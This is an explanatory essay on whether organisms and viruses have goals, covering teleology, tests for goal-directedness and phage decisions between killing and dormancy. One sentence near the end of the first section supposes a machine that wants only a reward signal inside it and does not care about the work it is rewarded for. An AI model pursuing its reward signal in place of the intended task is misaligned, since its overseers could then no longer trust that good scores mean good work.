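# Do viruses and other organisms have goals, and where do goals come from?

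## What does it mean to say that an organism has a goal?

Biologists often describe living things by what they seem to be trying to achieve. They might say that a virus wants to reach a new host, or that a swallow flies south because it wants to escape the cold. We use the same word when we say that a woman walks into a café because she wants a cup of coffee. To explain what it means for an organism to have a goal, we need to explain what would make each of these statements true.

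The woman has a represented goal, meaning that something in her head stands for the coffee and steers what she does, so if the café is shut she looks for another. A virus is genetic material in a protein coat, without nerves or a brain, so if it "wants" to spread, something else must make that true. Perhaps the wanting is only an as-if goal, a biologist's way of summarising and predicting what viruses do, with no claim about anything inside them. The swallow is harder to classify because it has a brain, and researchers would have to investigate whether that brain holds anything like a wish for warmth.

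In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) distinguishes the settings in which scientists attribute goals to organisms. He begins with processes that reliably reach an endpoint, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog. Philosophers call these goal-directed, meaning that the system tends to reach or keep a certain outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances, though they dispute how to test for it. Researchers who study animal behaviour use the term more strictly, for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of a goal. Evolutionary biologists treat an organism's traits as means by which it pursues survival and reproduction. Okasha doubts that processes like the tadpole's growth form a single natural class. He thinks that some animals probably do act on represented goals, and he defends the evolutionary usage as a useful metaphor.

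### Natural selection and two kinds of "why"

The evolutionary sense of "goal" depends on natural selection. When individuals differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents, the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Suppose one virus particle in a thousand carries a mutation that gives it 10 per cent more descendants than its rivals in each round of infection. After 50 rounds its line makes up about a tenth of the population, and after 100 rounds about 93 per cent, although no particle aimed at anything. Fitness is expected reproductive success, here 1.1 for the mutant against 1 for the rest. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped its bearers' ancestors to survive or reproduce, so calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its history. Feathers help birds to fly, but many dinosaurs that could not fly already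 had them, so feathers cannot have first evolved for flight. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, describes selection as a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures of organisms.

There are two good answers to the question of why swallows fly south. One describes the proximate mechanism, which is how the bird's hormones, nerves and response to shortening days make it set off. The other explains why swallows evolved that mechanism, which is that ancestors that left before winter raised more young than those that stayed. The ornithologist and evolutionary theorist Ernst Mayr made this distinction standard. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) called the evolutionary kind of cause "ultimate", and he said in an interview for Web of Stories that a full explanation of any biological phenomenon needs both kinds.

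Saying that an animal wants something can lead people to confuse an evolutionary explanation of its behaviour with an account of what goes on inside it. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may explain this by saying that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. That is fair shorthand for the evolutionary explanation, but Okasha argues that it is almost certainly false as an account of what goes on in the bee, because a bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid for it to have such a want. In his view, the bee is acting on its hormones.

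Even where an animal tracks some outcome, that outcome may differ from the behaviour's function, meaning the benefit that led selection to favour it. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. They respond mainly to light, as experiments with lamps can show, but selection probably favoured the movement because of something that varies with light, such as safety from predators. Two biologists may agree on these facts even if one calls light level the goal and the other calls safety the goal.

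Mayr's distinction has critics. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (2011), Laland, Sterelny and colleagues found that biologists still widely accept it, with both good and bad effects. They are concerned partly because what organisms do now can alter the selection that acts on them later. Animals that take to a new food plant, for example, change which variants do well among their descendants. This is a good reason not to treat behaviour as a mere product of evolution, but the two questions are still separate, because the state of a bee's hormones is a different fact from the history of its ancestors.

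### Teleology and teleonomy

Long before Darwin, people explained living things by the ends they serve. This kind of explanation is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or goal, and it treats those ends as real purposes. In the *Timaeus*, Plato attributed the order of nature to a divine craftsman who arranged everything for the best. More than two thousand years later, William Paley argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that the eye must have had a designer.

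Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained how organisms could appear designed without a designer, but it did not settle how biologists should treat talk of purposes. In 1874 the botanist Asa Gray credited Darwin with bringing natural science back to teleology, and Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him. Others went in directions Darwin had rejected. Henri Bergson claimed that a vital impulse drove evolution, and the embryologist Hans Driesch thought that development needed a purposeful agent beyond physics and chemistry. By the middle of the twentieth century such ideas had fallen into disrepute, and many biologists had become wary of any language that implied purpose.

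The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought his colleagues had become too nervous about describing an animal's behaviour by its end. They would write that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. They thought the second description implied that the end, which lies in the future, causes the behaviour. Pittendrigh saw that it doesn't imply this, and in 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems so that biologists could describe the end without accepting that theory of causes. Teleonomy is goal-like organisation or behaviour for which the biologist claims no real purpose, usually because natural selection explains it. Information Philosopher's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* reproduces a letter, apparently from Pittendrigh to Mayr, in which the writer attributes the old confusion to a failure to separate the causes that historically produced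 a system from the causes at work in it today.

In *Teleonomy*, Hennig (2011) defends the core of this proposal but corrects its history. Hennig argues that a biologist has to recognise a thing as end-directed before asking what explains it, and that a good description should still hold if the explanation changes. But Pittendrigh was wrong to blame the faulty view of causes on Aristotle, who distinguished a thing's end from what produces it. The psychologist Floyd Allport had also used the word "teleonomic" before Pittendrigh, in 1937, to describe people by the purposes they seem to be carrying out, without assuming that a hidden trait drives them.

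Other philosophers saw no need for a new word. Ayala argued that teleological explanations in biology are indispensable as well as acceptable, and later in the 1970s Larry Wright summarized the reasoning by saying that a trait exists because of what it does. Hearts exist now because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, which helped those animals leave offspring, so the explanation doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one. If this is right, a biologist can say literally what a heart is for without implying that the heart, or the animal, wants anything.

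In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), the French biologist Jacques Monod held that science rests on the postulate that nature is objective and pursues no ends. Yet he also held that every living thing is, in words that Okasha quotes, "endowed with a project or purpose", and that a biologist who refuses to recognise this leaves out something essential to life. He resolved the apparent contradiction by arguing that all purposes arose from a process without purposes, which began with faithful copying. Once there were structures that reproduced themselves, chance mutations could persist if they helped the copying, and organisation that looks purposive built up from there.

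### Three ways a goal could be intrinsic to the world

Monod's answer leaves open in what sense these purposes are real. The claim that goals are intrinsic to the world, and not just a human way of talking, could mean three different things.

The boldest claim is that goals are facts about the world, like the mass of the Earth. On this view, any agent that knew enough could discover what to pursue by studying the world, whatever the agent's body or history. Plato's account is one example, since it includes a best arrangement of things for the craftsman to aim at. Another is the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's theory that evolution was heading for a spiritual "Omega Point". Biology does not support the evolutionary version, and Mayr wrote that research had found no evidence of goal-seeking in evolutionary lines.

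A more modest claim is that the goal belongs to the organism itself. A fork has a purpose only because people make forks and eat with them. If a gardener uses one to lift seedlings, its purpose changes, but the fork is neither better nor worse off. Aristotle thought animals differ from tools in this respect. In his view, each kind of animal has needs that follow from its way of life, and its parts are as they are because they serve those needs, without any craftsman having designed them. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant held that organisms differ from tools because their parts produce and maintain one another. A tree's leaves nourish the trunk that bears them, whereas no wheel in a watch produces or maintains another wheel. Kant was more cautious than Aristotle about what this proves. He thought people have to regard organisms as natural purposes to study them, but that this is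 a rule for inquiry and gives no knowledge of what organisms are in themselves.

Biologists still argue about this, now under the name of "agency", as Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes. Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities as conditions change. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne replied in 2025 that agency is either a new name for what biologists already study or a vague power that explains nothing. DiFrisco accepts that selection has made organisms goal-directed. But he says no one can test whether they devise the goals themselves, except in creatures that can report on their own minds. The essay gives the example of a hare running from a fox. No gene determines whether the hare darts left or right, and it did not have the goal of escaping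 the fox until the fox appeared. This is a good reason to think goals can arise on the spot. DiFrisco can agree, because a mechanism built by selection can also respond to circumstances, and the example does not show what the word "agency" adds to a description of that mechanism.

The remaining claim concerns what a goal is about. The woman in the café wants coffee, so her goal is about something outside her. A different creature might want only a certain signal in its own brain and use coffee to produce it. The two would behave alike until someone offered them the signal without the coffee. That would satisfy the creature, but the woman would still want her coffee. An organism can also have a goal that isn't about the outside world. The human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent, and if that is a goal, it is the body's own and concerns only the body.

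A goal can also be about the outside world without being set by it. When a predator comes near its young, the piping plover, a small shorebird, acts as if it had a broken wing and draws the predator away. Carolyn Ristau found that this display is highly sensitive to where the intruder is and how it moves. As Okasha recounts, she argued that the best explanation is that the bird wants to lead the intruder away. If so, the bird's goal is about something outside it, the distance between the predator and the chicks. Yet a fox on the same beach could know every fact the plover knows and want to get closer to the chicks. The environment alone doesn't explain the plover's goal, even if it acted through selection, because the same beach may have shaped the fox's ancestors too, and what selection left in each animal depended on whose offspring were at stake.

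Ristau may overestimate the plover. Portia spiders make detours towards their prey that look planned, but experiments traced these detours to a simple rule about horizontal lines in the spider's field of vision. If the plover also follows a simple rule, a father who lures a dog away from a pram would work just as well as an example.

The answer determines what biologists should count as evidence. If "the swallow wants to escape the cold" is shorthand for an evolutionary reason, they can look for evidence in survival and offspring. If it means that the swallow represents a goal, they need to find that goal in its brain. The answer also affects what people expect of artificial intelligence (AI). Quanta Magazine suggests that a proper theory of agency might show what it would take to build machines that form their own goals, and what benefits and dangers those machines would bring. Someone who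 believes that the world sets goals may expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to discover the same ones, and may find that reassuring. Someone who thinks that goals belong to organisms will wonder whether a machine that neither maintains nor reproduces itself can have any, or whether it has only its makers' purposes, as a fork does. If a machine's goal were about a signal inside it, its makers could reward it for good work without making it care about the work.

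## What makes a system goal-directed?

Hardly anyone thinks a marble in a bowl has a goal, yet it seems to fit the usual definition of a goal-directed system. It rolls to the bottom from any starting point in the bowl, and it rolls back after a nudge. Either the definition leaves something out or the marble differs from a living thing only in degree. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several tests for such cases, and five of them give quite different answers about ordinary things.

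### Five tests

The oldest of the five comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained goal-directedness by negative feedback, in which a system receives a signal showing how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this by comparing a room's temperature with the setting on its dial and turning on the heating if the room is too cold. The marble doesn't use feedback, because nothing in it registers its distance from the bottom. Mayr thought that feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise. Okasha adds that feedback alone cannot explain behaviour directed at something that doesn't exist. A salmon may be swimming towards the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up, and it still seems to have a goal even though it can receive no signal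 from the stream.

Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a pattern that all goal-directed systems share, whatever they are made of. Nagel required plasticity, meaning that the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. He also required persistence, meaning that it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Because the marble might appear to meet both requirements, he followed Sommerhoff in adding a third, orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the laws of physics must allow the disturbance and the correction to vary independently. A room can be cold while the heating is off, and only the thermostat's wiring links the two. The marble fails this requirement because its position on the slope determines the force that pulls it back.

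The biologist Daniel McShea also treats persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness, but he explains them by something outside the system. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) restate their view that goal-directedness arises from external fields, which are physical structures that extend through space and have a value at each point, such as the scent of food spreading through water. This view makes it harder to exclude the marble, because gravity is a field too. Babcock and McShea reserve the word "agency" for systems with the right internal hierarchy to control themselves.

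The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as goal-directed if treating it as having goals helps us predict its behavior. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it would have if it were rational. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance. Someone watching a cheetah stalk a gazelle can predict that it will crouch when the gazelle looks up, because it wants to catch the gazelle and would fail if the gazelle saw it. If such predictions work well, Dennett sees no further question about whether the cheetah *really* wants anything. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it.

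Other researchers look for an inner representation of the goal, such as the one behind the woman's trip to the café. As Okasha describes it, the system compares this representation with its actual state and then changes that state. The representation need not be conscious, and it can guide a salmon towards a stream that no longer exists. Mayr similarly proposed that an evolved genetic program encodes the goal. Nagel objected that this kind of program also produces the knee jerk, which isn't goal-directed. Okasha thinks that genes respond too much to their surroundings to be comparable to a program.

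Representations are hard to observe, so researchers infer them from behaviour. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal acts for a goal only if its action depends on whether it currently wants the outcome and on whether the action still produces that outcome. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike is acting out of habit. Okasha finds the second condition too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to learn what causes what.

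Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose the newest test in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They imagine removing an entity from its place and putting it down at random in its normal environment, meaning the conditions and things with which it routinely exchanges material, energy or information. If it can maintain itself and reproduce for some time, it is a candidate for having goals. If it can do so only when someone fits it back into a particular position in a larger system, any goal belongs to the larger system. A human gene fails because the cell would generally not copy a gene moved to a random spot in the nucleus, since copying has to start from special sites on the DNA. Outside the nucleus, the cell might break the gene down as foreign material. Most organs also fail, because a surgeon has to reconnect them to the body's other systems. Most organisms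 pass, and so do honeybee colonies, which beekeepers routinely move.

Whether a system counts as goal-directed can depend on the environment one chooses, and Bourrat and Barron accept that this choice is partly arbitrary. For example, retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. Some carry instructions for all the special proteins they need, so they pass the test if their environment is the cell. Others pass only if their environment includes neighbours that supply the proteins. The requirement to reproduce is also a problem, because a neutered cat cannot reproduce but can look after itself and still has goals, such as getting food. Bourrat and Barron can admit the cat because one statement of their test requires reproduction only "where applicable", but the test then relies mostly on self-maintenance.

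### Where the tests disagree

Bourrat and Barron discuss only living systems, but the last column also applies their test to the marble and the thermostat.

| | Negative feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Intentional stance | Represented goal | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | Only without orthogonality | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Barely | Arguably | No |
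| Gene | No | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Heart | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cheetah | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Only the cheetah does well on every criterion. It corrects its course when the gazelle turns, and it can start a hunt from many positions. If any animals besides humans represent their goals, mammals probably do. A cheetah can also keep feeding itself and breeding after wardens move it to another part of the savannah.

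The thermostat easily passes the feedback test. Its dial setting might also count as representing a temperature, because the device compares the setting with the room's temperature. We can predict its behavior by taking the intentional stance, but this adds little, since anyone who knows the thermostat's design can predict it just as well. The thermostat fails the relocation test because it can't repair or copy itself.

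A gene corrects nothing on its own, and the cell copies and repairs it. Yet evolutionary biologists make good predictions by treating a gene as an agent that tries to increase its number of copies. Some philosophers also hold that genes represent the traits they help to produce, a view that Okasha calls controversial.

The heart pumps more blood when the body needs it, but much of the mechanism that controls this lies outside the heart. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood describes its design, which we can understand without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

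The tests give different results because they concern different things. Feedback and representation concern mechanism, while persistence and plasticity mainly concern behaviour. Dennett's stance concerns whether describing a system as having goals helps an observer, and relocation concerns whether there is a self-sustaining thing that could have a goal. Two people can therefore agree about everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

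### Can behaviour reveal the goal?

A system's behaviour may show that it has a goal without showing which one. Okasha writes that the goal is "heavily underdetermined by the process's actual behavior", meaning that the same behaviour fits many different goals. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) give two examples in *Biological agency*: animals tend towards death wherever they start and whatever happens to them along the way, and many living things tend to stay in contact with the ground. If persistence and plasticity were enough to make an outcome a goal, death and closeness to the ground would be among their goals.

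Nagel could answer part of this. He required internal adjustments that keep the system on course. When a doctor postpones a patient's death, the patient's body does not normally work to bring it forward again, so death would not count as a goal. Orthogonality would also exclude the case of animals staying on the ground, because gravity holds them there much as it holds the marble in the bowl.

Goals are harder to identify in *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. The males mate so frantically in the breeding season that their bodies break down, and they die soon afterwards. Males lived longer when researchers kept them from mating. Someone who only watched a male could not tell whether his behaviour was serving a goal or defeating one. DiFrisco and Gawne say that we can only determine whether the behaviour is adaptive by finding out whether males that behave this way tend to have more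 offspring.

They conclude that a goal must show up in something researchers can detect besides the outcome itself. For organisms that don't represent goals, they think natural selection is the only plausible candidate, and that being goal-directed is the same as being adapted. This lets them explain mistakes. For example, some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because the surface looks like water. On their account, this behaviour is still directed at water because selection favoured ancestors that laid eggs there.

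Natural selection can rule out many implausible goals, but it does not pick out a single one. It favoured cheetahs that caught prey because they raised more cubs. Bourrat and Barron note that catching prey and producing offspring are equally legitimate descriptions of a cheetah's goal, on different timescales. Okasha similarly points out that when one useful effect leads to another, calling one of them *the* function is partly a convention.

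In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) answer this kind of objection in general terms. Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how cells build bodies, and David Resnik apply the word "goal" much more widely than DiFrisco and Gawne do. They hold that a system has a goal whenever the tools of goal-based sciences, such as control theory, help researchers predict and control it. By their account, a thermostat has persistence and plasticity but a lump of granite does not. They agree that researchers have to disturb a system and see how it responds, not just watch it.

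Levin and Resnik give the example of the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium interferes with the worm's cells and makes its head degenerate, but the worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium, by increasing the activity of just a handful of genes. Levin and Resnik describe barium as a completely new kind of stress for the worm. If so, its cells are not just repeating a response that evolved to deal with barium. They also treat efficient control as evidence of goal-directedness. In another experiment, a stimulus in the first 24 hours led an animal to regrow a leg over a year and a half, so the researchers did not have to direct every cell.

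The barium experiment narrows the choice of goals, since someone who saw only the first stage might have thought that the worm's goal was to lose its head. But the experiment doesn't show whether the goal is to have a head or to survive. Efficient control is weaker evidence of a goal, because a match can start a forest fire that burns for weeks, and the fire has no goal. Levin and Resnik also say that detecting agency is "observer-dependent (not objective)", which is close to Dennett's view. This gives less support to the view that the worm has the same goal regardless of who studies it.

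Philip Ball, the science writer who wrote the Quanta Magazine essay, replies to DiFrisco and Gawne in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*. He accepts that it is fair to ask how anyone can identify a goal that an animal fails to reach. He answers that decision-making circuits in a fox's brain govern its pursuit of a hare, and that researchers can detect these circuits whether or not the fox catches the hare. He also argues that cells correct errors when they copy DNA, and that there can be no errors without goals.

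Ball is convincing about the fox, but his answer depends on examining its brain circuits. Okasha recommends the same approach, and DiFrisco and Gawne can accept it for animals that represent their goals. It gives less support to Ball's claim that a virus pursues bacteria, since a virus has no brain circuits. The argument from errors is weaker, because a copying error is a difference between the copy and the original, and selection can explain why cells have machinery that removes such differences. Ball writes that "evolution introduces goals", so here he and his opponents disagree mainly about whether to call the result a goal or an adaptation.

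### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Henry Potter, who works on theories of agency, told Quanta Magazine that the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to develop measures of its different dimensions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The paper is about methods for artificial systems, but its main example is a mouse in a maze.

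One of these methods scores a mouse's behaviour by how well we can predict its movements if we assume it is doing its best to reach some cheese. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score. Rajcic and Søgaard then suppose that the maze contains no cheese. Every path is now equally good, so a mouse that is searching hard looks the same as one that is wandering. The measure's inventors had shown that the score in this case is zero, but that is because the maze is empty, and the mouse may still want cheese.

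Putting the cheese back doesn't show what the mouse's goal is. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, either for its own sake or only to stop feeling hungry. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

Experiments can answer many questions about what exactly the mouse wants, so these questions are less damaging than they look. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse beforehand. Each experiment can rule out some alternative descriptions, though no series of experiments will rule out all of them. Okasha's point about Dennett, that a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear cases on either side, also applies here.

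Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. Two systems may pursue the same goal through very different internal mechanisms, so there may be no common pattern to find. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They cite research that found brain activity in mice corresponding to progress through a task, and take this to show that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

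To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, which are computer programs loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each network learned to sort points in one of two tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal connections, and it did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in such systems.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the program that read the connections may be at fault, although two types of program failed in the same way. Giving a network new points from both tasks would probably show which task it had learned. If so, its connections must contain the difference, and the reading programs missed it. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points has a goal in the sense that a mouse does. It is easier to accept their more modest conclusion that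 measures of goal-directedness show how well a model fits a system, and can still be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

### Could it have a goal, and does it help to say so?

Bourrat and Barron's approach lets biologists talk about goals without first settling these disputes. They separate whether a system is a candidate for having goals from whether talking about goals helps explain it. The relocation test applies only to the first question. Bourrat and Barron don't try to decide which candidates really have goals, because that would require an account of what it takes to represent a goal. They consider only the goals of survival and reproduction.

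Whether a system is a candidate for having goals doesn't settle whether it is useful to describe it in terms of goals. A gene isn't a candidate, but biologists learn a good deal by treating it as if it were trying to spread. A heart isn't a candidate either, but saying that it pumps blood is enough for many purposes, and much shorter than a full mechanical account of blood flow, muscle and nerves. A bacterium is a candidate, but a biologist can explain how it switches its genes on and off as a series of chemical steps, without mentioning goals. A cheetah is a candidate, and it can also help to say that it hunts in order to eat.

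This explains why the gene passes Dennett's test but fails the relocation test. Dennett's test concerns usefulness, and biologists can find it useful to talk about a gene's goals even if the gene has none. Bourrat and Barron's criterion does not settle whether a thermostat has a goal. Someone who thinks it does can ask why maintaining oneself should matter, and Bourrat and Barron offer the criterion as a rough guide for biologists, not as a general theory of goals.

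Describing behavior in terms of goals is useful partly because it leaves out detail, but leaving out detail can also mislead. Biologists once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, and so overlooked how the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals do some things for the good of their group, and critics replied that he had ignored what happens to individuals. Bees and other animals are good candidates for having goals because they are organisms, but biologists still attributed the wrong goals to them.

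## Does a virus pursue anything?

Viruses reproduce and evolve, but they depend on living cells for nearly everything they need to reproduce. Ball's claim that a virus pursues bacteria is about bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists know enough about how phages work to ask what, if anything, does the pursuing.

### The particle and the infected cell

Outside a cell, a phage is a particle called a virion, which can't swim, feed or repair itself. *Look Who's Talking* (Abedon, 2019) puts the virion's "search" for bacteria in quotation marks, since the virion moves only by diffusion. Collisions with water molecules push it around at random until it meets a bacterium. If it attaches, its genome can enter the cell.

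The viral genes then redirect the cell's machinery to copy the viral genome and make viral proteins, which assemble into new particles. Finally, the cell bursts, a step called lysis, and releases the particles. Phage T4, which infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, usually takes 20 to 25 minutes to get from infection to lysis.

The virus particle, or virion, and the infected cell differ so much that biologists disagree about which of them is the virus. Miller, Reber and colleagues (2023), in *Cellular and Natural Viral Engineering in Cognition-Based Evolution*, describe several proposals that the virus is the infected cell. In one, virions are like spores, and the virus is the cell that makes them. Some biologists call that cell a "virocell". Dupré and Guttinger, in *Viruses as Living Processes*, argue that the virus is the whole repeating cycle, in which the virion is only a temporarily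 stable stage.

Their point matters for goals because studying a virus particle outside a cell may not show what the virus does inside one, just as studying a stored acorn wouldn't show whether oak trees respond to drought. But the infected cell also contains enzymes, fuel and protein-making machinery that the bacterium built. If the cell does something clever, it isn't obvious that the virus is responsible.

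### To kill the host or lie dormant

The best reason to think that a virus might pursue something comes from temperate phages. After entering a bacterium, a temperate phage may multiply and kill the cell, or its genome may join the bacterium's DNA and lie dormant. Biologists call the choice between these routes a decision. While the phage is dormant, the bacterium copies the viral genes each time it divides, so the phage spreads without making particles. The phage can later become active again and kill the cell.

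Researchers have studied the switch between dormancy and lysis most closely in phage lambda, another virus of *E. coli*. A phage protein called the cI repressor keeps lambda dormant by binding to the viral DNA and blocking the genes that lead to lysis. As *Quorum sensing across bacterial and viral domains* explains, phages of this kind cannot start to kill the cell until something inhibits the repressor. Whether a newly infected cell builds up enough cI for dormancy depends largely on another phage protein, CII, which turns on the gene for cI. The cell's enzymes quickly break CII down, but several phages in one cell make more of it than a single phage does, and a starving cell breaks it down more slowly, so both conditions favour dormancy. If something later damages the bacterium's DNA, the cell's emergency response makes cI cut itself in two, and the phage starts to multiply.

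*Timescales modulate optimal lysis–lysogeny decision switches and near-term phage reproduction* (Shivam, Li and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance of dormancy at about 20 per cent when one phage infects a cell and about 80 per cent when five do. The outcome depends on how fast a few proteins build up, and chance plays a large part, so even with five phages about one infection in five kills the cell. The increase in dormancy looks prudent, because a cell that has taken in five phages is probably in a place where phages are common and uninfected bacteria are running out.

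### A signal from earlier infections

Other phages respond to infections in cells they have never entered. Erez, Steinberger-Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Communication between viruses guides lysis-lysogeny decisions*, found this while testing whether infected bacteria warn other bacteria. They infected cultures of *Bacillus subtilis* with one of four phages, waited three hours, and filtered out the bacteria and the phages. They then put fresh bacteria into the used liquid and infected them with the same phage. The used liquid made no difference with three of the phages, but with the fourth, phi3T, it protected many of the bacteria from lysis.

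An enzyme that digests proteins removed this effect. The used liquid also failed to protect bacteria that lacked a working transporter for peptides (short chains of amino acids), so the active substance was probably a peptide. Erez and colleagues searched phi3T's genome for a gene that could encode one and found a peptide six amino acids long. When they added a synthetic version, 48 per cent of the bacteria carried a dormant phage an hour after infection, compared with 18 per cent without it. The signal therefore came from the phage's own genes. They called the system "arbitrium", after the Latin word for decision.

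Arbitrium works through three phage genes. When phi3T infects a bacterium, the cell makes and exports a longer form of the peptide AimP, which enzymes outside the cell trim to its final six amino acids. The cell also makes AimR, the receptor for AimP. When AimP is scarce, AimR binds to a single site on the phage's DNA and switches on a third gene, *aimX*, which promotes lysis. As more cells become infected, AimP builds up in the surrounding liquid and nearby bacteria take it in. If phi3T later infects one of these bacteria, AimP binds to AimR, and AimR comes off the DNA. In the experiments, *aimX* activity then fell more than twentyfold, and dormancy became more likely.

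The peptide takes time to build up. Erez and colleagues started a culture with one phage for every thousand bacteria. They could detect the peptide after two hours, and it reached an effective level after two and a half to three hours, when phages were no longer scarce. The signal is also specific. A related phage, spBeta, uses a peptide that differs in three of its six amino acids, and neither phage responded to the other's peptide. A search of known genomes found 112 versions of the AimR gene, nearly all in phages or in dormant phage DNA.

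Later work changed the account of what happens after AimP binds. Zamora-Caballero, Chmielowska and colleagues (2024), in *Antagonistic interactions between phage and host factors control arbitrium lysis–lysogeny decision*, found that the cell starts reading the DNA at *aimP* but normally stops before it reaches *aimX*. AimR lets it continue. In phi3T, *aimX* encodes a small protein that disables MazF, a bacterial toxin that cuts up RNA and halts growth. The bacterium usually keeps MazF in check with an antitoxin. Once AimP has shut off *aimX*, MazF can act, which favours dormancy. In bacteria without MazF, phi3T went dormant far less often, so the phage's switch depends partly on a toxin made by its host.

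### Why would such a signal evolve?

*Repeated outbreaks drive the evolution of bacteriophage communication* (Doekes, Mulder and Hermsen, 2021) uses a mathematical model to find out when selection would favour a signal like this. Each infection releases an amount *c* of the peptide. If the culture starts with *K* bacteria, the peptide reaches a level of about *cK* once phages have infected them all, so its level roughly indicates what share of the bacteria has been infected. Phage variants compete in this culture for some hours. Then 1 per cent of the phages move to a fresh culture, and another outbreak begins.

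Doekes and colleagues first simulated phages that could not respond to the signal. With enough time between transfers, the winning variant went dormant in about 4 per cent of infections, whatever the conditions. This is bet-hedging, since a few phages are always dormant and can survive if the hosts run out. When the phages could respond to the signal, the winning variant killed every host it infected when the signal peptide was below a threshold, and always went dormant when it was above. A variant with this strategy started as 1 per cent of the phages and quickly displaced the best bet-hedger.

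They also derived a formula for the best threshold, θ*:

θ* = *cK* / (2 − 1/(*bB*))

Here *B* is the number of new phages that a burst releases, and *b* is the chance that a phage infects an uninfected bacterium it attaches to. If *bB* is 2, the switch should come when two-thirds of the bacteria have been infected. If *bB* is 100, it should come at just over half. A phage that switches too early makes too few particles to compete, and one that switches too late has few bacteria left in which to lie dormant.

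The signal evolves in the model only if outbreaks keep happening. Once phages and bacteria settle into a steady state, the peptide stays at a constant level and carries no useful information. If the transfers are very frequent, hosts are always plentiful, and phages that always kill their hosts outcompete the rest. The model gives good reason to think the signal *could* have evolved for this reason, but nobody had measured its main quantities in phi3T's group, so Doekes and colleagues took most of their estimates from phages that infect *E. coli*.

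Bruce, Lion and colleagues (2021), in *Regulation of prophage induction and lysogenization by phage communication systems*, used the same reasoning to predict that the peptide should also stop dormant phages from reactivating, and at a much lower level than it takes to make newly arrived phages go dormant. As predicted, 5 nanomoles of peptide per litre reduced reactivation in their experiments, whereas it took 250 to make newly arrived phages go dormant significantly more often. Aframian and colleagues (2022), in *Dormant phages communicate via arbitrium to control exit from lysogeny*, also found that phages keep signalling while dormant. Bruce and colleagues showed that dense bacterial cultures break the peptide down, so a falling level can mean that uninfected hosts have arrived.

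A dormant phage's prospects also depend on the health of its host. In *Temperate phage evolve to integrate host stress and quorum signals*, Bruce, Manley and colleagues (2026) model how much a dormant phage contributes to the future phage population and how much a burst of *B* particles would contribute. Selection favours lysis when the burst would contribute more. A host with damaged DNA may die before it divides, which lowers the value of staying, but bursting out is also worth little if there are no other hosts. In experiments, the phage phi3T responded to both conditions. Damage to the host's DNA brought dormant phages out, and a high level of the signal peptide made them less likely to leave even a damaged host. The model predicts that newly arrived phages avoid dormancy in damaged cells at every level of the signal, but in the experiments a high level made them more likely to go dormant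 there.

### How the virus does on the tests

The virus particle, or virion, does badly on the tests for goal-directedness. If a current carries a virion away from a bacterium, nothing in the virion registers the change or corrects for it. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't help either, since we can already predict where the virion will go from diffusion. Bourrat and Barron's relocation test gives a less clear result. A virion moved to another part of a bacterial culture can still infect a cell and multiply, but in a normal environment without host cells it can do nothing. As with retrotransposons, the result depends on what counts as the environment, and even in the culture, the cell does the copying.

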